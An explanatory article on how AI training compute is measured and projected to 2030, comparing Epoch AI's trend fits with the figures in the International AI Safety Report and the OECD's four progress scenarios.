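# Projections of AI training compute to 2030: assessment reports and independent trend forecasts compared

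## What is training compute, and what does a projection to 2030 claim?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The kind of model behind a chatbot has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run large amounts of data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters until its predictions improve. Since about 2010, developers have increased the arithmetic in their largest training runs roughly four- to fivefold every year. Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how long this growth can continue, and they usually extend to 2030.

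The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. Totals for modern models run to 25 digits or more, so researchers write them in scientific notation, where 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed rather than the total amount of work. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or at most 3.56e18 FLOP in an hour (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026). At that speed, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

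Installed capacity is also a speed, the combined speed of all the AI chips that a company, or the world, has in operation. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100. Turning a forecast of installed capacity into a forecast of training compute requires assumptions about what share of the chips will be used for one run, and for how long. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, assumed in its study of growth to 2030 that one company could use 10% to 40% of the supply and that a run would last two to nine months. For the same chip supply, the highest combination of these assumptions gives 18 times as much training compute as the lowest.

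Training compute also excludes most of the computing a developer does. The figure usually covers only the training of a model's final version, not the experiments that came before or the computing used to answer users' questions afterwards. Research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

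### Why forecasters and lawmakers use the figure

Model performance has tracked training compute closely enough for developers to plan around it. Under the "scaling laws" that Bengio and colleagues describe, a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount across many kinds of task. Epoch AI calls compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. Still, a forecast in FLOP is not a forecast of what models will be able to do, because scaling laws are observed regularities that may break down at larger scales, and they predict technical measures of error rather than usefulness. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains fitted the scaling laws. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, so the same amount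 of compute should produce better performance in 2030 than it does now.

*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. *Recital 111* includes in that total the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further to adapt it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts fine-tuning in a separate column, so the same model can have two different training-compute figures that are both correct.

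A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. If the compute used in the largest runs grows four- or fivefold a year, it increases tenfold about every year and a half. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If trends continue, Epoch AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers a threshold will cover by then depends heavily on the growth rate.

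### Two ways to estimate a training run

When a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, analysts can count the operations directly. For a language model the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from the two passes that the computer makes for every token. In the forward pass, the model produces a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains.

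The formula needs adjusting in some cases. If the developer trains on the same data twice, those tokens count twice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, only the active parameters count. The formula also ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

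Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because software rarely splits the work perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test, since Meta published far more about it than most developers do about models of that size. The Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Counting operations gives:

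6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

This matches the total that the team itself reports. For the hardware method, Epoch AI gives 16,000 H100s and 72 days. The team's utilisation was between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training, with 41% for one stage on the full set of chips. At 86,400 seconds to the day:

16,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.41 × (72 × 86,400) ≈ 4.0e25 FLOP

The two results differ by about 6%, and downtime accounts for some of that gap. During one 54-day stretch, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, and the Llama Team claims only that more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training. Subtracting 10%, the most that figure allows, lowers the hardware estimate to 3.6e25, so the operation count lies between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. The duration is the least certain input because it comes from Epoch AI, not from Meta's own account.

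Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers may use either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Outsiders can seldom estimate compute that precisely. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP from the training hardware and duration, and labels the figure low-precision. Where even those details are missing, analysts can fit curves to the test scores of models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would explain another model's scores. Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence range to each entry in its database. The range is a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models and a factor of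 31 for speculative ones, of which Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. An error of 31 times equals more than two years of growth at recent rates. Since GPT-4 is a common starting point for projections, this uncertainty carries through to the projected FLOP totals.

### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which training compute is multiplied each year. If a baseline model used C₀ FLOP and the growth factor is g, then after t years the projected compute is:

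C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

Some authors give a doubling time instead. The conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Fourfold annual growth means a doubling every 6 months, and fivefold growth a doubling every 5.2 months. To go the other way, raise 2 to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. Stated as doubling times the two rates look almost the same, but compounding pulls them apart:

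| Years from baseline | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 256 | 625 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 3.1 |

After five years, a difference of less than a month in doubling time becomes a threefold difference in compute. That gap is large for anyone planning a power station, but much smaller than the uncertainty about the training compute of some individual models.

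Epoch AI tested the same arithmetic on a past period. It started from GPT-3, the largest model of May 2020 at 3e23 FLOP, and projected forward to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth gave 1e25 FLOP and fivefold gave 3e25, on either side of Epoch's estimate of about 2e25 for GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the analysts chose the growth rates after seeing the models. When they used only data from before GPT-3, the plausible rates ran from 3x to 7x a year. Over five years, the highest of those rates would give almost 70 times as much compute as the lowest.

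### What a projection has to state

A 2030 projection that AI compute will grow a thousandfold can't be checked unless "AI compute" is defined. The term might refer to the compute used in the largest single training run, the compute used to train a typical frontier model (one among the largest of its time), or installed capacity, and these may grow at different rates.

The thousandfold rise also has to be measured from a particular model and date. Bengio and colleagues mention both a 3,000-fold rise from today's models and a 10,000-fold rise from GPT-4. They put today's largest runs above 1e26 FLOP, at least five times the estimate for GPT-4, so the 3,000-fold rise from today's models would lead to a larger run than the 10,000-fold rise from GPT-4.

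"By 2030" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the first day of the year or the last. At current rates, training compute grows by a factor of four or five in that one year, which is more than the difference between 4x and 5x annual growth compounded over five years. A projection should also state its annual growth factor, so that readers can test it against each year's new models instead of waiting until the end date.

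A projection's meaning depends on whether the forecaster writes "will", "would" or "could". If a forecaster says that a training run of a given size *will* happen by a given date, the forecast is wrong if no such run appears. If the forecaster says only that it *would* happen if the trend continued, a shortfall shows that the trend broke, but the arithmetic is still correct. A claim that developers *could* train such a model is even harder to refute, because companies might have the chips and electricity but decide that the model is not worth the money. Readers who drop the "could" when they repeat a figure turn an estimate of what is possible into a prediction of what will happen.

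These differences in wording follow from the kind of work behind each figure, and projections to 2030 come from three kinds of source.

Assessment reports summarise existing research for policymakers under an official mandate. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Because the report synthesises existing research, its compute projections can be no better than the studies it draws on.

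Feasibility estimates work out the largest training run that supplies of power, chips and data would allow. Using this method, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, will likely be feasible by 2030. It left open whether developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Trend extrapolations assume that compute will keep growing at its past rate unless there is a reason to expect a change, so the result depends on how well analysts have measured past growth. Epoch AI recommends assuming growth of 4x to 5x a year before accounting for any bottlenecks or speed-ups.

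## How fast has training compute grown, and how is the rate measured?

Epoch AI arrived at its rate of 4x to 5x a year by collecting data on past models, estimating each one's training compute, choosing a group to study, and fitting straight lines to the data. Each step involves judgement, and different choices have produced rates from about 3x to more than 10x a year from the same database.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

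Epoch AI's *Inclusion* limits the database to models that reliable documents describe, that have a learning component, and that have been trained. The database held more than 3,700 models by 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Growth studies use far fewer models than the databases contain, and they usually start from notable ones. In 2024 a model counted as notable if it had a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, was historically important, or ran inside a widely used product. Analysts then drop any model that lacks a release date or a compute estimate. For one fit covering models up to September 2025, Epoch AI started with a database of more than 2,700 models and ended with 428.

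For the second step, Epoch's analysts enter the developer's own compute total where one exists and otherwise estimate it.

The third step is to choose the group of models. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the database defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. A model stays in the group even after later models use more compute, so the group covers the frontier at every date.

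The last step is a regression, which fits this line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. Compute that grows by a constant factor each year follows a steepening curve on an ordinary chart, but its logarithm follows a straight line. The regression picks the values of a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible. Because the distances are logarithmic, a model with ten times the compute that the line predicts pulls on it as hard as a model with a tenth. The annual growth factor is then:

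g = 10ᵇ

A slope of 0.7 means that compute grows about fivefold each year, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

The analysts use the bootstrap to see how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample. They draw new samples at random from the list, letting the same model appear more than once, and refit the line each time. The middle 90% of the slopes gives the 90% interval, which reflects the scatter among models but not any bias shared across the compute estimates.

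Individual models scatter widely around the trend. In the 428-model fit, the line accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN and xAI's Grok 4 came out within a month of each other in the summer of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute differ by a factor of about 50,000. The fit gives a central growth rate of 4.7x a year, although the headline above the same chart gives 4.4x. The interval for the slope is still fairly narrow, at 4.3x to 5.2x a year, because the fit uses hundreds of models spread over 15 years.

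### What the 2024 analysis found

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in its 2022 paper. It gave a separate rate for each group:

| Group | Period | Annual growth | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
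| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models, recent | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

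The intervals are 90% ranges, except those for recent top language models and for Meta, which Epoch labels as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

Training compute for language models grew unusually fast, at 9.5x a year. The analysts attribute this to language models starting well below the largest AI systems of the time and then catching up. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3. If the analysts are right, the 9.5x rate reflects a catch-up that has already ended, and extrapolating it to 2030 would be a mistake.

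Growth in training compute for frontier models as a whole slowed earlier, around 2018. One plausible explanation is that researchers in the early 2010s used only a small part of the computing power available to them. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of chips. Beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. The analysts offer this explanation tentatively and say they lack the data to establish the cause.

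### How choices of group, window and line move the rate

The measured growth rate depends a good deal on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI's 2022 paper counted a model as large-scale if its compute was far enough above the average for models from the same two-year period. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year from 2010, compared with 5.3x for the top-10 rule. Moving the cut-off anywhere from the top 5 to the top 20 has much less effect, keeping the rate between 5.2x and 5.4x.

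Growth rates measured over short periods are also uncertain. Between February 2022 and May 2024, the training compute of notable models grew 4.4x a year, close to the long-run rate, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x. That is too wide to show whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down. Rates for small groups of models are similarly uncertain. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9x a year, but there are only five of them and the interval runs from 4x to 63x.

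The measured rate also depends on the shape of the fitted line. Growth slowed around 2018, so a single straight line fits frontier models poorly. Analysts can let the line bend, so that the two parts meet at the break, or let it jump as well. They also have to decide whether to include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. With a line that bends, the recent frontier rate is 3.3x a year if both systems are included and 4.2x if they are left out. Leaving them out and letting the line jump as well raises the rate to 4.8x. The lowest and highest rates come from nearly the same models, but over five years 3.3x compounds to about 400-fold growth and 4.8x to more than 2,500-fold.

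Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because they distorted the trend, moving the frontier rate by almost a full point. In Epoch's later list of notable models, the two systems no longer look unusual. AlphaGo Zero is listed at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20, both well below a 2016 Google translation system at 6.6e21. Epoch's analysts may have corrected an error or changed what they count, but in either case, revising two old entries can remove the distortion.

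### The current figure

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. An undated Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The central estimate is the same as the 2024 result for top language models since mid-2020, but the interval is about half as wide.

The difference between growth of 4x and 6x a year matters for 2030 because, over five years, the higher rate gives 7.6 times as much training compute as the lower one.

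The update date may also be later than the newest data behind the fit. According to Epoch AI, the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. That period would end in autumn 2025 if counted from January 2020, or in early 2026 if counted from mid-2020. The 10,000-fold and 5x figures are both rounded, so this is only a rough check, but it is a reason not to treat the 5x as a measurement of growth during 2026.

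### Why the median model tells a different story

A much lower rate appears in a June 2026 paper on national control of AI technology. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, took Epoch's notable models and compared the median for each year, meaning the model in the middle when all of that year's models stand in order of compute. The median grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. Their summary of the data also gives the mean and the largest model for each year, which makes it possible to work out growth in all three:

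| Statistic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth 2023–24 | Growth 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (FLOP) | 6.3e22 | 3.0e24 | 4.1e24 | 48x | 1.35x |
| Mean (FLOP) | 2.1e24 | 6.2e24 | 4.0e25 | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| Largest (FLOP) | 5.0e25 | 3.8e25 | 5.0e26 | 0.8x | 13x |

The size of the largest model fell slightly in the year when the median jumped, and grew 13-fold in the year when the median barely moved.

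A median can behave like this because it doesn't depend on how large the largest models are. The 2025 sample has 37 models, so the median is the nineteenth, and all 18 models above it could have used ten times as much compute without changing it. The mean is instead too sensitive to the largest models, since the largest one accounts for about a third of the 2025 total.

A median also shifts when the mix of models changes. The sample shrank from 65 models in 2023 to 37 in 2025, and small systems dropped out. The smallest model in the 2023 sample used 4.9e16 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists for PeptideBERT, a model that predicts properties of short protein fragments. The smallest in 2024 used about 12,000 times as much. Clancy and Naugle attribute the jump to the arrival and rapid evolution of large language models. Some of it may reflect which models were listed with a compute estimate,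 and a yearly median can't separate the two effects.

The median describes a typical notable model, but Clancy and Naugle use it to set a baseline and a growth factor for future frontier models. They chose the notable group because the frontier group adds at most ten models a year, many of them with missing data, and they acknowledge that their values may be too low. If compute grew 1.35x a year from the 2025 median, it would reach about 1.8e25 FLOP in 2030, which is less than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. Clancy and Naugle don't make this projection themselves. They call their factors preliminary and also list a faster one, 2.4x to 3.0x a year, from a study of hardware costs. The fit to frontier models is a much better guide to the largest training runs.

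### The AI Index's five-month doubling

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field, is a common source for the statement that training compute doubles about every five months. As a growth factor this is:

g = 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its notable models from Epoch AI's dataset, so it does not independently confirm growth of 5x a year. The report also cautions that this hand-picked collection is "not a census" of AI models. Our World in Data's chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) also uses data adapted from Epoch AI. Any errors in Epoch's estimates would therefore carry over to both.

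A doubling time rounded to "five months" could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 months, so annual growth could be anywhere from 4.5x to 6.3x. Epoch's own fit to notable models falls within that range, at 4.7x a year, or a doubling every 5.4 months.

### Errors in single estimates

Outside analysts have less information than they did a few years ago. Stanford HAI reports that frontier developers have stopped publishing parameter counts, although analysts can still estimate training compute in other ways. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* sorts Epoch's figures by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch estimated it.

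A common rule of thumb is that estimates of training compute are accurate to within a factor of two where developers have disclosed the relevant details and about five where they haven't. Epoch AI's confidence labels are more cautious, allowing a factor of 3 for well-documented models, 10 for a middle class and 31 for speculative ones. The medical language model MedBERT is an example of the middle class. Its paper reports a week of training on one chip but omits the numerical precision, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch's labels may also overstate the error in compute, because each label covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects whichever is least certain.

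Errors of this size matter most in comparisons between two models. Epoch's estimates imply that training compute grew 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, the rate could be from 3.5x to 5.8x. If it is off by a factor of five, the range is 2.5x to 8x.

In a fit to many models, independent errors largely cancel out. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are as likely to be too high as too low. A bias that affected old and new models equally would not change the measured growth rate, because it would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grew as disclosure declined would change it. If estimates were accurate five years ago and have since drifted steadily to half the true values, a measured rate of 5x a year would correspond to a true rate of 5.7x. If they had instead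 drifted to twice the true values, the true rate would be 4.4x. This uncertainty is about as large as that in the published interval and would add to it.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To see where the growth came from, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip for top-10 models since 2018:

| Factor | Annual growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
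|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of training run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

The factors multiply, so the analysts compare their contributions using logarithms. By this measure, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for roughly the remaining quarter. Most of the growth has therefore come from developers using more hardware for longer, which costs money. Run length also can't keep rising at this pace indefinitely.

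These shares depend somewhat on the sample. Among top-5 models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the data start in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x. The total of 4.17x is lower than the current headline figure of 5x because it covers frontier models of every kind since 2018, while the headline figure covers language models since 2020.

The three factors don't multiply to the fitted total. Rounded to one decimal place, they give:

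1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6

Rounding explains very little of the gap, since the unrounded factors multiply to only 3.65. The main cause is missing data. A developer may name its chips without saying how many it used, or give the number of chips but not the length of the run. Each trend line is therefore fitted to a somewhat different set of models, so the slopes need not multiply exactly.

To test this, the analysts took only the models with all three values, multiplied the values for each model, and fitted one line to the products. The products grew 4.27x a year, which differs from 4.17x by an amount well within the statistical noise. Utilisation has also improved by about 1.1x a year. That estimate is based on only 22 models, and the analysts left it out of the breakdown.

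A projection built from the rounded factors gives about 580-fold growth over five years, less than half the 1,260-fold growth that the directly fitted rate gives.

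## What do the assessment reports say about 2030?

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives three different multiples for the growth of training compute to 2030: 125, about 3,000 and 10,000. None is the report's own measurement. It cites Epoch AI for the last two and gives no reference for the first. They differ because they assume different growth rates, periods and starting models.

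### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the assessment. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. An interim report came out in May 2024 for the second summit, held in Seoul, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

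For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sent drafts to outside specialists, the panel of government nominees, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers could comment, but the writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the text. The report's compute figures are therefore not official forecasts by any of the governments involved.

Almost all the research on compute growth that the report summarises comes from Epoch AI, and people from Epoch AI also helped write the report. Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho were in the writing group for the January 2025 edition. Besiroglu also co-wrote the 2024 feasibility study that both editions cite for 2030. Ho was in the writing group again for the 2026 edition, and Jaime Sevilla, the study's first author, was an informal reviewer. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, but it means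 the report isn't an independent check on Epoch's numbers.

### The 2025 figures

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) estimates that training compute for cutting-edge models grew about 4x a year over the previous decade. If that continued, the largest models would use roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the end of 2026, and around 10,000 times as much by the end of the decade. Citing Epoch's feasibility study, the report judges this growth rate technically possible until about 2030, but says it is unclear whether the economic returns would justify the expense.

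The two milestones don't quite fit the stated rate. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, fourfold annual growth gives about 190 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026, nearly twice the edition's figure. It gives about 12,000 times by the end of 2029 and 50,000 times by the end of 2030, so the 10,000-fold milestone fits only if the decade ends with 2029. Rounding to powers of ten probably explains most of the mismatch, but people could still disagree about whether a given model was on schedule.

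Two shorter updates followed in 2025. In October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the four models with the largest training runs had all come out that year. They also found that many of the biggest recent gains in capability had come from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of data, and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. If models can improve this much without larger training runs, a forecast of training compute is a weaker guide to capability. In November, Bengio (2025) covered safeguards and risk management in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

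### Three multiples in one section

All three of the 2026 multiples appear in the edition's section on capabilities by 2030. A fourth figure, for chip supply, stands beside the last of them:

| Place in the section | Multiple by 2030 | Counted from | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary box | 125x | not stated | "forecasts", with no reference |
| Main text | about 3,000x | today's largest models | growth of 5x a year; two Epoch AI pages |
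| Technical supplement | 10,000x | GPT-4 | "existing growth rates"; Epoch AI's feasibility study |
| Technical supplement | 100,000x | GPT-4 | what chip production could support; the same study |

The first two figures are both powers of five:

5³ = 125

5⁵ = 3,125

At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes almost exactly five. The edition came out in February 2026. At that rate, growth would be about 530-fold by the start of 2030, just under four years later, and about 2,700-fold by the end of that year. 3,000 is therefore a fair rounding for the end of 2030, but 125 is too low for either date. Spread over five years, 125-fold growth would mean only 2.6x a year, about half the rate in the main text.

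The edition doesn't explain the gap, so any explanation is inference. The box's 125-fold figure may be deliberately cautious. The box describes what could happen "without hitting hard limits", and if 3,000-fold growth is feasible, 125-fold growth is too, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But Bengio and colleagues also write in the main text that compute could keep growing at current rates, which they put at 5x a year, without fundamental bottlenecks in chips or energy. A cautious estimate based on power or chip supply would also be unlikely to equal an exact power of five, as 125 does.

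It seems more likely that someone compounded the same rate over three years instead of five. In the earlier edition, Bengio similarly turned a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods into a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026. That is three years of growth (3 cubed), although the edition came out only two years before that date. If the 125 also rests on an unstated starting point, that point would have to be around the start of 2027 for a forecast to the start of 2030. That is almost a year after publication, so a slip is more plausible than a deliberate choice.

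The 3,000 figure better reflects what the writers found in the research, because it comes with a growth rate and sources that a reader can check. A policymaker who reads only the summary box will see a figure 25 times smaller.

### Where the figures come from

Six neighbouring entries in the reference list support the section's statements about compute, data and their growth. Four are Epoch AI publications: its database of models, its trends dashboard, its 2024 analysis of growth in training compute, and the feasibility study. The fifth, on whether developers will run out of text, shares three authors with the feasibility study. Only the sixth, on using more computing power to answer questions, shares no author with the others.

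The main text cites the dashboard and the 2024 analysis for its 3,000-fold figure. The figure is based on growth of 5x per year, which is the upper end of the range in the 2024 analysis's title ("4-5x per year") and matches the dashboard's figure for frontier language models.

The supplement's 10,000-fold figure is based on "existing growth rates" that are lower than the 5x a year in the Safety Report's main text, as well as on an older baseline. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reproduces a chart from the feasibility study. According to the chart's note, the trend estimate for 2030 assumes growth of 4x a year since GPT-4's release. At 5x a year, growth from GPT-4 would pass 10,000-fold around the end of 2028.

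The likely reason is that the passage is older than the rest of the section. Much of it repeats the 2025 edition almost word for word:

| Statement | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth in training compute | 4x a year | 5x a year |
| Trend to 2030, relative to GPT-4 | 10,000x | 10,000x |
| Chip production sufficient for | 100,000x GPT-4 | 100,000x GPT-4 |
| One company's share of data-centre AI chips | 10% to 40% | 10% to 40% |
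| Power for the largest run in 2030 | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 4 to 16 gigawatts |
| Electricity use of all AI computing in 2026 | similar to Austria or Finland | similar to Austria or Finland |

The 2026 edition gives a higher growth rate and takes its power estimate from a newer study, but it keeps the 10,000-fold figure that went with the old rate. It also keeps a projection of electricity use "by 2026" from a report published in 2024. The near-identical wording strongly suggests that nobody recalculated the 10,000-fold figure.

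The higher rate also reduces the margin that the supplement claims for chips. When the trend implied 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, having enough chips for 100,000 times left a tenfold margin. By Epoch's estimates, the largest 2025 model in Clancy and Naugle's sample used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. A 3,000-fold increase from there would reach about 70,000 times GPT-4's compute, which would reduce the margin to a factor of about 1.4.

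In the 2025 edition, Bengio cited estimates that limits on moving information between chips, and on the time needed to process data, would cap training runs at somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times the size of GPT-4's. The lower end of that range matches the trend figure for 2030. He added that new techniques or simple workarounds might remove the problem. The 2026 supplement discusses power and chips in its passage on physical infrastructure but omits these limits.

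### What the 2026 edition says could stop the growth

Bengio and colleagues treat investment as the main uncertainty. They added a sentence to the old passage on chips saying that nobody knows whether spending will continue at similar levels. A current frontier training run costs about $500 million in computing alone, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Many businesses are struggling to adopt AI successfully, and consumers' trust in it is still low on average. If the revenue doesn't come, companies may cut their spending sharply, and training compute would then grow much more slowly than 5x a year.

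The size of that bet depends heavily on which multiple is used. The 2025 edition estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year. At that rate, a run 3,000 times larger than today's would cost about 670 times as much after five years, or more than $330 billion. A run 125 times larger would cost about $14 billion. Meta announced plans to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, so the smaller run would cost about a fifth of that budget and the larger run about five times it. These estimates are rough because prices may fall faster or slower than they have, but the larger run would cost 24 times as much as the smaller one either way.

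The writers are fairly confident that energy supply will not prevent growth before the end of the decade. They argue that new power infrastructure in the United States, and links between data centres in different regions, will probably be enough for training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts. However, they estimate that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and their argument doesn't show that there will be enough power for a run near the top of that range. They also cite a survey of expert predictions by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median forecast is that AI training and use will account for 7.4% of US electricity use by the end of 2030.

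Data could also run short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and say that training datasets are approaching that limit. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than that in 2024, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. Developers can turn to images, video and model-generated text. Generated text works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without such checks, errors may build up as each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Video is also difficult to use, according to Bengio and colleagues, because a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text and developers need new techniques to train models on it efficiently.

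These arguments apply only up to about 2030. The writers say the evidence for later years has gaps, including the supply of training data and whether energy, chip production and capital can keep pace.

### The OECD's four scenarios

The Safety Report sets out four scenarios for AI progress without choosing one. They come from a working paper that Hobbs and colleagues wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly high-income countries on economic policy. The paper draws on published research, expert interviews and information available up to October 2025, and it does not represent the OECD's official views. Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and assign no probabilities to them.

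The scenarios describe what AI systems can do in 2030, and compute appears only as one of the causes. The table takes the compute assumptions for the first two from the OECD paper, and those for the last two from the summary by Bengio and colleagues. The last column shows how Hobbs and colleagues project the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human would need for the same work:

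| Scenario | What happens to compute | Assumed growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Larger runs stop producing better models, or developers can't obtain enough compute, data or investment | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure |
| Progress slows | Investors see lower returns, while shortages of energy, data and infrastructure slow further growth | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before |
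| Progress continues | Compute and data keep growing without substantial limits before 2030 | Doubles at the rate observed up to 2025 |
| Progress accelerates | Growth in computing for both training and use continues or speeds up | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |

None of these rows is a compute forecast. In the scenario where progress stalls, training runs might stop growing because investors withdraw, or they might keep growing for a time while the models barely improve. Hobbs and colleagues note that a technical plateau could coincide with high investment. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would therefore not prove that progress had continued, and progress could also continue with smaller runs because better algorithms could make up part of the difference.

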